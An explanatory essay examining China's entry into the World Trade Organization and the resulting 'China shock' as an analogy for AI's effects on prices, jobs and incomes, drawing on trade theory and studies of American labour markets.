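# China's entry into the World Trade Organization as an analogy for the economic effects of AI

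## China's entry into world trade and the comparison with AI

China joined the World Trade Organization (WTO), which administers a common set of trade rules for its member countries, on 11 December 2001. Chinese factories were already exporting large quantities of clothing, shoes, furniture and electronics, and over the next decade they exported far more. According to *Policy Uncertainty, Trade, and Welfare* (Handley and Limão, 2017), the share of the world's imports that came from China rose from 2 percent in 1990 to 11 percent in 2010, and the share of US imports rose from 3 percent to 19 percent.

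Economists use "China shock" to mean both this rapid growth of exports, from about 1991 to the early 2010s, and its effects on the economies that bought the goods. MIT Sloan's *What is China shock?* defines it more narrowly as the decline of American manufacturing after 2001. This definition leaves out the first decade of export growth and everyone who gained from lower prices.

People have recently started using China's entry into the World Trade Organization as a guide to the economic effects of artificial intelligence. AI systems can write software, draft documents and analyse data cheaply, so firms can now use them for some of the work they once had to pay people to do. People who make the comparison treat AI as a new low-cost producer of office work, as China was of manufactured goods, and look at how China's entry affected prices, jobs and incomes.

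### How China became a large exporter

The growth began with changes inside China. Under Deng Xiaoping, who led the country from 1978 to 1989, the government began opening the economy to trade and foreign investment in 1984. In 1992 it gave markets a larger role, privatised firms and eased controls on workers moving to where the jobs were. Foreign companies responded quickly, and their direct investment rose from 1 percent of China's economic output in 1991 to 6 percent in 1994, according to *Trade and (Local) Labor Markets*, a set of lecture slides by the MIT economist David Autor (2026). Between 1998 and 2007 total factor productivity in Chinese manufacturing (output relative to labour, machinery and all other inputs) grew by an average of 8 percent a year, fast enough to double in nine years.

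Joining the WTO took China more than 15 years. China applied to join the WTO's predecessor, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, in July 1986. Each interested member then negotiated separately with China over access to the Chinese market, and the most generous concessions applied to all members, according to *Background Information on China's Accession to the World Trade Organization*, a summary by USTR, the office that negotiates trade agreements for the American government. The United States and China agreed on terms on 15 November 1999. WTO ministers approved the whole agreement in Doha on 10 November 2001, and China became the 143rd member a month later.

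From 1980, Chinese goods entered the United States at ordinary tariff rates only because the president waived, every year, a section of the Trade Act of 1974 that would have denied China those rates. *Public Law 106-286* (2000), dated 10 October, provided for an end to the yearly waivers by allowing permanent normal trade relations (PNTR) once China joined the WTO. President George W. Bush's *Normal Trade Relations Treatment Executive Order* (2001) extended PNTR to Chinese products from 1 January 2002.

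China's exports then grew by 30 percent a year from 2001 to 2006, more than double the rate of the previous five years, according to Rogelberg (2026) in *‘The gains will be substantial’*. Its manufactured exports to the United States nearly quadrupled between 2000 and 2006, according to *How China's WTO Entry Led to Lower Prices in the US* (2017), a National Bureau of Economic Research summary of work by Mary Amiti, Mi Dai, Robert Feenstra and John Romalis. New exporters accounted for 69 percent of the increase, established exporters with new products for 16 percent, and firms selling more of their existing products for the remaining 15 percent or so.

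Autor divides the episode into three periods by import penetration, the share of a country's spending on a product that goes to imports. China's share of American spending on manufactured goods began to rise between 1991 and 2000, rose faster from 2001 to 2010, and levelled off over the next decade. Handley and Limão calculate that this share grew more than tenfold between 1990 and 2010. Even in 2010, it was no more than about 7 percent.

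### Accession was not a single switch

American markets were already open to Chinese goods before China joined the WTO in December 2001, the point at which short accounts of the episode tend to begin. China already paid the American tariffs that applied under normal trade relations, which averaged about 4 percent in 2000, and the rates on its goods hardly changed on accession. The Dispatch's *Getting the ‘China Shock’ Right* (2024) points out that imports from China had grown more than sixfold in the decade before permanent normal trade relations (PNTR).

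The risk of a tariff increase did fall. If the yearly waiver had lapsed, the average tariff on Chinese goods would have jumped from 4 percent to 31 percent. After the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989, Congress voted every year through the 1990s on a bill to revoke China's status, and the House of Representatives passed it three times. Handley and Limão argue that the threat held back exports although Congress never carried it out. To sell in the United States, a firm must first spend money on finding buyers or adapting its products, and it cannot recover that money if it later has to leave. When a 31 percent tariff may arrive next year, the firm does better to wait until it knows more. Once the low tariff is permanent, firms no longer have this reason to wait, and they enter.

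In data on thousands of products, Chinese exports to the United States grew faster between 2000 and 2005 in the industries that had stood to lose most, where the gap between the two tariff rates was widest. The effect appeared only in industries where exporters face start-up costs they cannot recover. It remained when Handley and Limão controlled for shifts in American demand and Chinese supply, using other countries' sales to the United States and China's sales to other countries. They calculated from a model fitted to these data that the end of the threat raised Chinese exports to the United States by 32 log points, or about 38 percent, which is roughly a third of the growth in those years on the same logarithmic scale.

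Not everyone accepts that the fear was so strong. According to The Dispatch, renewal was truly in doubt only in 1992, when it took a presidential veto to preserve China's status, and by the late 1990s most importers expected the waivers to continue. This is a fair objection to the size of the estimate, because removing the fear would explain less if the fear was weak. But it doesn't explain the pattern across products as well, since exporters who saw no danger would have had no reason to expand fastest in the goods where the danger had been greatest.

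Accession also lowered what Chinese factories paid for imported materials. A factory that imports steel or electronic components pays China's tariff on them, so cutting that tariff lowers the cost of making its exports. China's average import tariff fell from about 15 percent in 2000 to 9 percent in 2006. Some of the cuts that USTR lists were far deeper. The tariff on car parts was to fall from 23 percent to 9.5 percent by 2006, and the tariffs on computers and semiconductors were to end by 2005. Amiti and her co-authors found that cheaper inputs made Chinese exporters more productive and drew new firms into the American market. They credit these tariff cuts with at least two-thirds of the fall in American manufactured-goods prices that resulted from accession.

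This two-thirds can't be added to Handley and Limão's third, because they are fractions of different things. Handley and Limão's third is a share of all the growth in Chinese exports, and the rest of that growth is left to every other cause, including the reforms of the 1990s. The two-thirds that Amiti and her co-authors found is a share of a change in American prices, and only of the part that they trace to WTO entry. China was also loosening other rules in the same years. It had restricted which companies could import and export, and it phased those limits out over three years. It lifted limits on textile exports and relaxed its prohibitions on foreign investment. No estimate separates the effects of all these measures, and it is not clear that one could, because they reinforced one another.

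Although the estimates differ, in all of them American tariff policy accounts for the smaller part of the China shock. This makes the episode easier to compare with AI, because a firm can buy work from an AI system without waiting for its government to lift a tariff. Chinese manufacturing became cheaper and more capable over about two decades, and a change of rules partway through sped up its sales. 2001 is therefore a poor date from which to measure how fast such a shock arrives, since starting there leaves out ten years of growth.

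### The terms economists use

Comparative advantage explains why a country can gain from trade with a partner that is better at everything. David Ricardo set out the idea in 1817, using the example of England and Portugal trading cloth and wine. Suppose that Portugal needs one day of labour to make a barrel of wine and two to make a bolt of cloth, while England needs four days for the wine and three for the cloth. England is slower at both, but it gives up only three-quarters of a barrel of wine to make an extra bolt of cloth, while Portugal gives up two barrels. England therefore has the comparative advantage in cloth, and both countries gain if they trade a bolt for a barrel. Comparative advantage determines which goods each country makes, but it doesn't guarantee workers a good wage. In the later models based on Ricardo's in Autor's slides, a country whose workforce grows without becoming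 more productive makes a larger share of the goods and earns a lower wage.

A country's terms of trade are the price of its exports relative to the price of its imports. A country that sells aircraft and buys shirts gains when shirts become cheaper, because it can buy more of them with the money from each aircraft. It loses if the country that sells the shirts learns to build aircraft and drives down the price of aircraft.

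Purchasing power, or real income, is money income divided by a price index. If a worker's pay stays at $1,000 a week while the index falls from 100 to 98, that pay buys about 2 percent more. A worker who has lost their job pays the same lower prices but has much less to spend.

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of what producers make inside a country, whoever owns them. National income is what the country's residents earn, at home or abroad. When an American company owns a factory in Shenzhen, the factory's output adds to China's GDP, and its profit adds to US national income.

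### How the two cases line up

The comparison matches each party to the China shock with a counterpart in the market for AI work. The parties are reasonably well known for China, but most of their AI counterparts are still uncertain.

| | China shock | AI |
|---|---|---|
| The new producer | Factories in China, many of them new to exporting and some in foreign ownership | Is the producer the AI system, the company that trained it, or the firm that puts it to work? |
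| What it sells | Manufactured goods such as clothing, footwear, furniture and electronics | Which kinds of work can AI supply well enough to replace what people sell? |
| Who buys | Households abroad, and foreign manufacturers that use Chinese parts | Do the savings reach households, or do they stop with the firms that buy the work? |
| Who competes with it | Manufacturers and their workers in importing countries, and rival exporters elsewhere in Asia | Which workers, in which places, and what else can they do? |
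| Who is paid | Chinese workers, and the Chinese and foreign owners of the factories | Who receives the income when the producer draws no wage? |
| What limits its supply | The movement of workers from farms to cities, investment, the cost of inputs, trade barriers | How tightly do chips, electricity and capital hold back the supply? |

The comparison can still be useful for some purposes when one row matches badly. A price forecast depends heavily on what limits supply and who buys. Whether the producer earns a wage matters less for prices but a great deal for how income is divided.

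### Who draws the comparison, and what one case can show

Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, offers the most hopeful version of the comparison. In a post for Apollo (2026), he wrote that AI is repeating the China shock, including its offsetting gains. *Is AI the new China Shock?* (Franz, 2026) compares current spending on data centres and chips with China's investment boom after accession. Franz, an economist at the investment firm Capital Group, also lists several differences between the two. Tristan Harris, a technology ethicist formerly at Google, uses the comparison as a warning. Fortune (2026) quotes him calling AI "NAFTA 2.0", after the North American Free Trade Agreement, which did not include China. Autor, who named the China shock with David Dorn and Gordon Hanson, rejects the parallel. Rogelberg reports that Autor expects AI to displace workers by taking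 over functions within many jobs, whereas Chinese competition hit particular industries and regions.

The arguments about this comparison all concern a single episode, China's entry into world trade. Forecasters usually prefer to base a first estimate on a reference class, a group of similar past cases. With twenty cases of a large, cheap producer entering world markets, they could count how often wages fell in the countries that bought from it. With only one, they can't estimate how often that happens, or separate what was typical of such an event from what was peculiar to China or to a decade that ended in a global financial crisis.

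A single case can refute a general rule. Economists once generally believed that workers who lost their jobs to imports would retrain or move fairly soon. Autor and his co-authors found, as MIT Sloan recounts, that wages and employment in the hardest-hit places stayed depressed for at least a decade, which refutes the claim that labour markets always adjust quickly. A single case can also show how an effect comes about and how large it once was, but not how likely it is to happen again. Slok's forecast of substantial gains depends on that likelihood, since he makes it on the condition that history is a guide.

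The China shock also belongs to more than one class of events. In a 2021 article that The Dispatch quotes, Hanson wrote that losing a job does the same lasting damage whether the cause is imports, robots or a virus. If he is right, forecasters who want to know what happens to displaced workers can study automation, the Great Recession and the COVID-19 pandemic alongside the China shock. Recessions don't help them predict who will earn the income from a new low-cost producer, because a recession doesn't create one.

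## The case that cheap AI work enriches its buyers

When a new producer sells something for less, buyers save money. Households can spend the savings on other things, and firms can use them to cut prices or hire. On the hopeful reading of the comparison, AI will lower the price of office work as China lowered the price of manufactured goods, and buyers will gain more than the people who used to sell the work lose.

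### Slok's forecast

In a post for Apollo dated 5 May 2026, Slok wrote that China's entry hit American manufacturing hard, but national unemployment stayed low because service industries grew, exports rose and businesses expanded. He expects AI to affect office work the same way, with immediate job losses in the exposed occupations and offsetting gains that keep overall unemployment down. Cheaper Chinese inputs helped American businesses grow and hire, and he thinks AI is already raising productivity and speeding up the formation of new businesses. He adds that half of all job growth since 1980 came from occupations that did not exist then.

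In an earlier post that Rogelberg describes, Slok used the Jevons paradox to argue that even the exposed occupations might grow. The paradox is named after a nineteenth-century economist who noticed that Britain burned more coal after steam engines became more efficient. If AI halves the cost of a medical scan and patients then want three times as many scans, radiologists have more work even though each scan takes less of their time. The number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10 percent over the past decade, while AI took over parts of the imaging process. That growth fits the argument, although an ageing population would also need more scans.

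Apollo has a commercial interest in what investors believe about the economy, so Slok's evidence is worth checking, but he also publishes bad news. In July 2026 he suggested that AI was holding down wages without reducing the number of jobs, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI*. If he is right about wages, the low unemployment he forecast in May would be much less reassuring, because the unemployment rate doesn't measure earnings. It also leaves out people who have stopped looking for work.

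### Cheaper goods for households

An invented economy, Home, illustrates where the buyers' gain comes from. Home has 100 hours of labour. In an hour, a worker can make 2 shirts or provide 1 service, such as a haircut, and households spend half their income on each. Before trade, Home puts 50 hours into shirts and 50 into services, and consumes 100 shirts and 50 services. A shirt is worth half a service, because Home gives up that much to make one.

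Foreign factories now offer shirts for a quarter of a service each. Home stops making shirts and puts all 100 hours into services. It keeps 50 services and sells the other 50 abroad for 200 shirts, so households have as many services as before and twice as many shirts. For households that always split their spending equally between the two, real income can be measured as the geometric mean of the quantities (the square root of their product). Real income rises from 70.7 to 100, or by 41 percent.

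| | Hours worked | Shirts consumed | Services consumed | Real income | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before trade | 100 | 100 | 50 | 70.7 | |
| Shirts imported, everyone in work | 100 | 200 | 50 | 100 | +41% |
| Shirts imported, a tenth of hours idle | 90 | 180 | 45 | 90 | +27% |

Some of the shirt makers may not find other work. If a tenth of the hours go idle, Home produces 90 services, keeps 45 and trades the other 45 for 180 shirts. Real income is still 27 percent higher than before trade, and it would stay above its old level until about 29 of the 100 hours were idle. A country can therefore gain from trade even with many people out of work.

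If each hour belongs to a different person, 90 people are 41 percent better off and 10 have lost their whole income. The 90 could pay about 8 percent of their income to give the other 10 their old standard of living, and still be 30 percent better off than before trade. But the market doesn't require them to, so whether the 10 receive anything depends on the government or on charity.

The gain is 41 percent only because households spend half their income on shirts. If they spent a tenth, the same halving of the price would raise real income by about 7 percent. Chinese goods never made up close to half of American spending, so America's gains from lower prices must have been much smaller than Home's.

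### Cheaper inputs for firms

Most of the customers for office work are firms, since households buy few legal contracts or lines of code. Much of the gain from cheap AI work therefore reaches firms first, as lower costs. Autor points to this as a difference from China. In remarks quoted by Rogelberg, he said that American firms experienced Chinese competition as someone else suddenly charging much less, whereas many firms will experience AI as an increase in productivity.

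Many firms bought from China as well as competing with it, and American manufacturers had been turning to foreign suppliers long before 2001. The imported share of the inputs used by American goods producers rose from 7 percent in 1972 to 18 percent in 2000, according to *Trading Tasks* (Grossman and Rossi-Hansberg, 2006). Firms had begun to buy office work from abroad too. American imports of business, professional and technical services, which include bookkeeping and computer programming, grew by more than 66 percent in real terms between 1997 and 2004.

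Grossman and Rossi-Hansberg modelled how wages change when firms move such work abroad. In their model, production consists of many tasks, some done by low-skilled workers and others by high-skilled ones. Foreign labour is cheaper, but doing a task at a distance adds costs, which are higher for some tasks than for others. A firm first moves the tasks that are easiest to do at a distance and stops when it reaches one that costs the same in both places.

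Suppose a product takes ten hours of low-skilled work, one for each of ten tasks, at a home wage of $20 an hour. The three easiest tasks would cost $8, $12 and $16 abroad, including the extra costs. The firm moves those three, and its bill for low-skilled work falls from $200 to $176. It would have saved the same amount if its low-skilled workers had become about 14 percent more productive, which is why the model treats cheaper offshoring as a gain in the productivity of the workers whose tasks moved.

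Cheaper offshoring can raise the wages of low-skilled workers at home. A firm's average cost for low-skilled work is the home wage, *w*, multiplied by Ω, a number below 1 that falls as offshoring gets cheaper and is 0.88 in the example. In a small country that makes two goods with two kinds of labour, world prices fix the amount firms can pay for low-skilled work, *w*Ω, so *w* has to rise when Ω falls. Firms that use a lot of low-skilled labour save the most, so they expand, hire the displaced workers and bid up their pay.

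In other kinds of economy the same workers can lose. When a large country produces more goods that rely on low-skilled labour, the prices of those goods fall, and low-skilled wages fall with them. In a country that makes only one good, displaced workers can't move to another industry, and firms will rehire them only at a lower wage. Low-skilled wages still rise if the cost saving outweighs these effects. Wright (2013) also concludes from theory that wages may rise or fall, depending on the size of the productivity gain, the number of workers displaced and the size of the country.

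Offshoring saves almost nothing at first, because a task that has only just become worth moving costs nearly the same at home and abroad. Firms save mainly when the tasks they have already moved get even cheaper. In the one-good country, the first waves of offshoring are therefore the most likely to lower wages, and later ones can raise them.

The same reasoning applies to tasks that firms give to software. When an AI company cuts its prices, its customers save on every task they have already handed over and can afford to expand. When a new system can do one more task for slightly less than a person's wage, the firm saves little, but the person still loses the work. Workers therefore stand to gain more from steep price cuts than from many new abilities that each save firms little.

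Grossman and Rossi-Hansberg also apply the model to skilled tasks such as programming and accounting, which are closer to what AI does now. If tasks at all skill levels are equally easy to offshore, cheaper offshoring raises the productivity of every kind of worker equally, even in a large country. But the model assumes that everyone who loses a task finds other work, and that some tasks always remain cheaper to do at home.

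The clearest firm-level evidence that cheaper inputs help their buyers grow comes from China's own exporters. Amiti and her co-authors found that these firms benefited from tariff cuts on their materials. For richer countries, a 2019 review of research on trade and innovation found that access to imported inputs tends to encourage firms to innovate, while the evidence on import competition is mixed, especially for American firms. The economics blogger jzmazlish quotes the review in *Should we be scared of China's surpluses?* to answer people who fear that Chinese exports will slow growth elsewhere. The review supports the hopeful reading on one point, since it suggests that a firm is more likely to benefit from a cheap foreign producer when it buys from that producer than when it competes with it.

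### The 50 percent rise in manufacturing

Rogelberg supports Slok's case with a much larger figure. She writes that cheaper parts from China helped make American factories more productive, and that this raised real manufacturing value added by 50 percent from 2001 to 2024. Value added is what factories earn from sales minus what they spend on materials, parts and services, and "real" means adjusted for price changes.

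The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Chain-Type Quantity Index for Real GDP* for manufacturing rose from 75.2 in 2001 to 111.9 in 2024, an increase of 49 percent. But about half of the increase came from one industry, computers and electronics. Government statisticians adjust output for quality, so if a new processor is twice as good as last year's and sells for the same price, they count each one as two of the old kind. With these adjustments, the industry's real value added grew more than fivefold over the period, according to the bureau. In current dollars, its share of manufacturing value added fell from about 12 percent to about 10 percent.

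*Measuring Manufacturing* (Houseman, Bartik and Sturgeon, 2015) shows how to remove the computer industry from the growth figures. Growth in manufacturing as a whole is approximately the average of each industry's growth, weighted by its share of value added in current dollars, so one can subtract the contribution of computers year by year. The paper found that without computers and electronics, manufacturing's real value added was about 5 percent lower in 2011 than in 2000. Applying the same method to the Bureau's figures from 2001 to 2024 reduces the 49 percent rise to about 25 percent, or roughly 1 percent a year.

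The improvements in computers were real, and official statistics may understate them. NBER's *Product Quality Improvement and US Manufacturing Productivity* (2025) summarises work by Enghin Atalay and three co-authors, who compared producer and consumer price indexes. Between 1997 and 2023, television prices fell by 3.0 percent a year in the producer indexes and by 15.4 percent a year in the consumer index, which captures more of the gain in quality. Yet nearly all of the growth in manufacturing productivity since 1987 came from computers and electronics. Houseman and her co-authors attribute most of that industry's gains to better product design and denser circuits, which had little to do with cheap parts from China.

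Cheap imports can also make value added look higher than it is. If a factory replaces a $10 American part with an equally good $6 Chinese one, price indexes tend to miss the saving because they follow the price of each part separately. The factory then appears to use fewer parts for the same output, so its measured value added rises. According to earlier work that Houseman and colleagues cite, this kind of error overstated growth in real manufacturing value added by up to a fifth between 1997 and 2007.

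Factories' total output rose by only 4.5 percent from 2001 to 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Manufacturing Sector* series, which measures the goods that leave the sector before subtracting the inputs bought from outside it. Value added can grow faster than output if factories use fewer inputs, but the gap can be hard to explain. Palladium's *How GDP Hides Industrial Decline* (2025), a polemic against the official figures, points out that American steel mills shipped 18 percent less steel by weight in 2023 than in 1997, while their real value added rose by 125 percent. It suggests, as a guess, that the mills' switch from iron ore to scrap metal distorted the calculation.

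The 50 percent figure is therefore poor evidence that Chinese inputs enriched American manufacturers. Even the remaining 25 percent shows only that value added grew while the inputs got cheaper. Crediting the inputs with that growth would require knowing how manufacturing would have done without them.

*The Buyers of AI Are Still Waiting for the Payoff* (Slok, 2026) reports that by August, AI had no detectable effect on the profit margins of the S&P 493, the large American companies in the S&P 500 other than the seven biggest technology firms. These companies were spending heavily on AI, but only the companies selling it had gained. Competition can force firms to pass their savings on to customers, so the public could still be benefiting. But flat margins make it harder to argue that AI is already helping its buyers in the way Slok described in May.

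### When the producer learns to make what the buyer sells

Home gained from cheap shirts because the foreign producer kept selling shirts and buying services. Suppose the foreign producer then becomes so good at services that their price falls, and a shirt once again costs half a service. Home is back to 100 shirts and 50 services. It has lost the whole 41 percent gain, even though nobody has raised a tariff and everyone has a job.

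Paul Samuelson, a Nobel Prize-winning economist, made this objection when he was 89. *An Elder Challenges Outsourcing's Orthodoxy* (Lohr, 2004) reported it as a challenge to prominent defenders of free trade, including Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve. Samuelson disputed their claim that the winners in a country must always gain more than the losers lose when a trading partner improves, though he did not dispute that trade itself was beneficial.

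*Where Ricardo and Mill Rebut and Confirm Arguments of Mainstream Economists* (Samuelson, 2004) models two countries and two goods. The United States has 100 workers, each of whom can make 2 units of good 1 or half a unit of good 2. China has 1,000 workers, each of whom can make 0.05 units of good 1 or 0.2 units of good 2. People split their spending equally between the goods, and real income is again the geometric mean of what they consume. With free trade, the United States specialises in good 1 and China in good 2. The table gives real income per person before trade, after it, and after two different kinds of progress in China.

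| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| No trade | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Free trade | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Free trade, and China becomes 4 times as productive in good 2, its own export | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Free trade, and China becomes 16 times as productive in good 1, the American export | 0.5 | 0.2 |

American income doubles when China improves at making what it already sells, because the United States can buy its imports more cheaply. It halves when China improves at making what the United States sells, because both countries then give up the same amount of one good to make more of the other, so they have no reason to trade. China ends up equally well off in both cases. The American loss lasts as long as the new technology does. Samuelson gave an example from office work, in which workers in South Dakota who had answered calls about his credit card lost their jobs and a firm in Bombay took over the calls.

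Several parts of the reply come from Samuelson's own paper. Progress in a partner's existing exports always helps the buyer, so the overall result depends on which kind of progress is more common, and his example was deliberately extreme. In all four recent models of trade with China that jzmazlish reviews, the United States gained on balance. The loss in Samuelson's example only cancels the gains from earlier trade, leaving the United States where it would have been without any trade. Tariffs couldn't restore the lost income, because a country that shut out Chinese goods would have the same real income of 0.5. Samuelson warned that a democracy that tries to protect itself this way may only do itself more harm. The world still gains, with the two countries' combined real income rising by a quarter in his example.

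With AI, countries that sell office work abroad face this risk. The United States exports software and professional services, but it also has many of the companies that make and use AI. India and the Philippines are more exposed because call centres, IT support and back-office processing employ many people there. Apollo's *Where Is the AI Jobs Shock?* argues that large-scale displacement should appear in those two countries first, and reports that it hasn't. But Samuelson's loss might not show up in employment figures. In his model, everyone keeps working, and incomes fall because the country's exports buy less. The prices that Indian and Philippine firms can charge foreign clients would therefore give an earlier warning than their employment figures.

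## The case that the comparison is a warning

In Samuelson's example, a country lost income while everyone stayed employed. People who treat the China shock as a warning about AI point instead to the American factory workers who lost their jobs, many of whom never found comparable ones. This loss was more visible, and few economists or politicians had expected it.

Tristan Harris made his "NAFTA 2.0" comparison on a podcast in November 2025. He said that China had emerged to do manufacturing work cheaply, and that now a "country of geniuses in a data center" would do all of the economy's cognitive work for less than the minimum wage. Angelo (2026), in *AI could trigger a global jobs market collapse by 2027*, reports that Harris also told listeners who worried about immigrants taking jobs to worry much more about AI.

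### The wrong trade agreement

Harris has the history wrong. NAFTA, which took effect in 1994, covered trade among the United States, Canada and Mexico, and had nothing to do with the Chinese competition he described.

The growth in American imports from China also differed from the growth under NAFTA in size and cause. Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2013), in *The China Syndrome*, report that imports from China, at 2007 prices, rose from $26 billion in 1991 to $330 billion in 2007. Imports from Mexico, Central America and the Dominican Republic rose from $38.5 billion to $183 billion. They think Mexican exports grew largely because American firms moved production there, whereas Chinese exports grew because of changes inside China and in how other countries treated its goods. Early research on NAFTA that they cite found no substantial effect on local labour markets, though wages grew more slowly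 in the exposed industries.

Comparing AI to China supports Harris's argument better than his own comparison to NAFTA. AI, like Chinese manufacturing, is improving for internal reasons, and economists have documented the harm from Chinese imports far more thoroughly than any harm from NAFTA. But the China shock doesn't support his forecast that AI will take all of the work. It shows that a producer with a small share of the market can do a lot of damage. Chinese goods made up only 4.6 percent of American spending on goods in 2007.

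### Comparing places

Too much else changed in the same years for national figures to isolate the effect of Chinese imports on jobs, so Autor and colleagues compared local labour markets. They divided the mainland United States into 722 of these markets, groups of counties called commuting zones, and checked whether employment fell further in the zones whose factories made the goods China was starting to sell.

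To measure a zone's exposure, they took the rise in American imports from China in each of 397 manufacturing industries. They assigned each zone a portion of that rise equal to its share of the country's workers in the industry, added up the portions, and divided by the number of workers in the zone:

exposure of zone *i* = Σⱼ (*L*ᵢⱼ / *L*ⱼ) × (Δ*M*ⱼ / *L*ᵢ)

Here *L*ᵢⱼ is the zone's employment in industry *j*, *L*ⱼ is national employment in that industry, Δ*M*ⱼ is the rise in imports, and *L*ᵢ is the zone's total employment. Suppose imports of Chinese furniture rise by $10 billion, and a zone with 100,000 workers employs 2 percent of the country's furniture makers. Its portion is $200 million, or $2,000 per worker. A zone of the same size with just as many factory workers has zero exposure if they all make things China doesn't sell to Americans.

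Imports can also rise because Americans are buying more. In a housing boom, Chinese and American furniture makers may both sell more, so imports and American jobs grow together and a simple comparison of the two understates the harm. To isolate the growth that came from China's side, the economists looked at what China sold, industry by industry, to eight other rich countries: Australia, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Japan, New Zealand, Spain and Switzerland. If Chinese furniture sales jump in all of these countries and the United States, the most likely cause is that Chinese factories have become cheaper or better. They predicted each zone's exposure from these sales and the zone's mix of industries ten years earlier, then compared the prediction with what happened to jobs. Economists call this the instrumental variables method.

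In the simple comparison, an extra $1,000 of imports per worker was associated with a fall of 0.17 percentage points in the share of working-age people employed in manufacturing. Correcting with the instrument raises the estimated fall to 0.60 points, although part of the difference comes from errors in measuring local employment.

The method would give misleading results if something else had hit the same industries in every rich country at once, such as a new machine that replaced furniture makers everywhere. The economists couldn't rule this out, but they found little sign that the exposed zones had already been losing factory jobs in the 1970s and 1980s, before China's rise. The estimate stayed between 0.51 and 0.68 when they left out computers, or clothing, shoes and textiles.

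### What happened in the exposed zones

The table gives the estimated effects over a decade of an extra $1,000 of imports per worker. An extra $1,000 is about the difference from 2000 to 2007 between a zone at the 75th percentile of exposure and one at the 25th.

| Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|
| Share of working-age people employed in manufacturing | −0.60 percentage points |
| Share employed in other work | −0.18 points (not statistically significant) |
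| Share unemployed | +0.22 points |
| Share neither working nor looking for work | +0.55 points |
| Average weekly earnings | −0.8 percent |
| Household wage and salary income, per working-age adult | −$549 a year |
| Government transfers, per resident | +$58 a year |

Most of the people who lost work in these zones dropped out of the labour force, so national unemployment could stay low, as Slok points out, even while many people were jobless. Few people seem to have moved away, since the study found no significant change in the number of working-age residents.

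Wages outside the factories fell by about 0.8 percent, while wages inside them did not fall measurably. Laid-off workers were looking for jobs in shops and on building sites just as local people had less money to spend there. Average factory pay may have held steady only because the lowest-paid workers lost their jobs first. If AI displaces office workers in the same way, their neighbours in other jobs could lose income too, and a count of exposed occupations would not include them.

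Justin Pierce and Peter Schott reached a similar conclusion in 2016. Like Handley and Limão, they compared industries by how far tariffs could have risen before PNTR, but they looked at American jobs instead of Chinese exports. After 2000, employment fell most in the industries where tariffs could have risen most. The European Union, which had long given China its ordinary tariffs, showed no such pattern. Automation that replaced workers in every rich country would have reduced employment in Europe too, so the comparison with Europe helps with the main weakness of the other design.

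### How many jobs

Press accounts sometimes say that Americans lost about 4 million jobs to China. In *David Autor on the Scars That Money Can't Heal*, a conversation with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, Autor uses that figure for the total number of jobs American manufacturing lost in seven years, and says China caused only part of the loss. His slides show manufacturing employment falling by 20 percent between 1999 and 2007. It started at about 17 million, so the total decline was roughly 3.5 million.

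| Jobs lost | What the figure counts | Period |
|---|---|---|
| About 4 million | All lost manufacturing jobs, whatever the cause | About seven years |
| 1.5 million | Manufacturing jobs lost to the growth of Chinese supply | 1990–2007 |
| 1 million | Manufacturing jobs lost to Chinese imports | 1999–2011 |
| 2.4 million | Jobs of all kinds lost to Chinese imports | 1999–2011 |

The 1.5 million comes from the 2013 study. Autor and colleagues multiplied their estimate by the growth in imports per worker and by the working-age population, which would give about 3.2 million, but they counted only 48 percent of that, the share of the variation in imports that they could trace to Chinese supply. MIT Sloan takes the last two figures from a 2016 paper by Autor and co-authors that covers 1999 to 2011, but dates the losses to 2001–2007. The larger of the two includes jobs at the factories' suppliers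 and at local businesses that depended on their workers.

Other economists have reworked the 2013 data and found a smaller effect. Manufacturing declined faster after 2000 than before, for many reasons, and places with a lot of factories were affected most. When Kirill Borusyak, Peter Hull and Xavier Jaravel (2022) allowed for this by letting the effect of a zone's manufacturing share differ between the two decades, the estimated loss per $1,000 of imports fell from 0.60 points to about 0.27. The smaller estimate still shows harm to manufacturing, but a national count based on it would be less than half as large.

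The economist Marianne Bertrand doubts that China was the main cause of the national decline in manufacturing employment. In *Comments and Discussion* (2021), she points out that manufacturing's share of employment fell in nearly a straight line from the mid-1960s to the early 2010s. Factory jobs did drop sharply in the 2000s, but mostly during two recessions, while Chinese imports rose steadily throughout. Many of the losses in the first recession came before China joined the WTO. This timing weakens the claim that China was the main cause but doesn't rule it out, because import growth was already under way in the 1990s and struggling firms may survive until a recession forces them to close.

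### Lost jobs and moved jobs

Any count of national job losses that starts from a comparison of regions needs an extra assumption about how trade affected the sheltered regions. Suppose employment falls by 5 percent in an exposed zone and by 1 percent in a sheltered one. The comparison gives an effect of 4 points. It gives the same result if employment falls by 2 percent in the exposed zone and rises by 2 percent in the sheltered one because firms there are exporting more or buying cheaper parts. Jobs disappeared in the first case but moved between zones in the second. A regional study can't distinguish the two because it removes any effect common to all regions. The 2013 study acknowledges this in a footnote, and its national count assumes that a zone with no exposure lost no jobs to China.

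James Heckman, a Nobel Prize-winning economist, and Hanming Fang argue that Chinese imports mostly moved jobs from one region to another, and that automation caused most of the decline in manufacturing. *Expect an AI Shock to Change the Job Market, Not Destroy It* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, summarises their op-ed. Heckman and Fang accept that exposed towns suffered and that displaced workers mostly stayed where they were. So a job that reappears in Houston is little use to a furniture maker in North Carolina, even if national employment hasn't changed.

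Their claim about automation is harder to assess. In the 2013 study, places with more routine work, which is easier to automate, did lose more factory jobs, but adjusting for this barely changed the estimated effect of imports. Bertrand questions whether a measure of routine work captures all the new technology that reached these industries.

Exports may have created some of the missing jobs. Robert Feenstra, Hong Ma and Yuan Xu weighed the jobs that American exports created against those that Chinese imports destroyed. AEI's *The China Shock, Revisited (Again)* (2025) describes research of this kind for 1991 to 2011, which found that export growth made up for almost all of the losses when researchers compared industries, and that gains and losses roughly balanced when they compared regions. But these were exports to the whole world, and many of them would have grown without China's rise.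 The findings are therefore good evidence that trade as a whole did not cause a large net loss of American jobs, but weaker evidence that China's entry created as many jobs as it destroyed.

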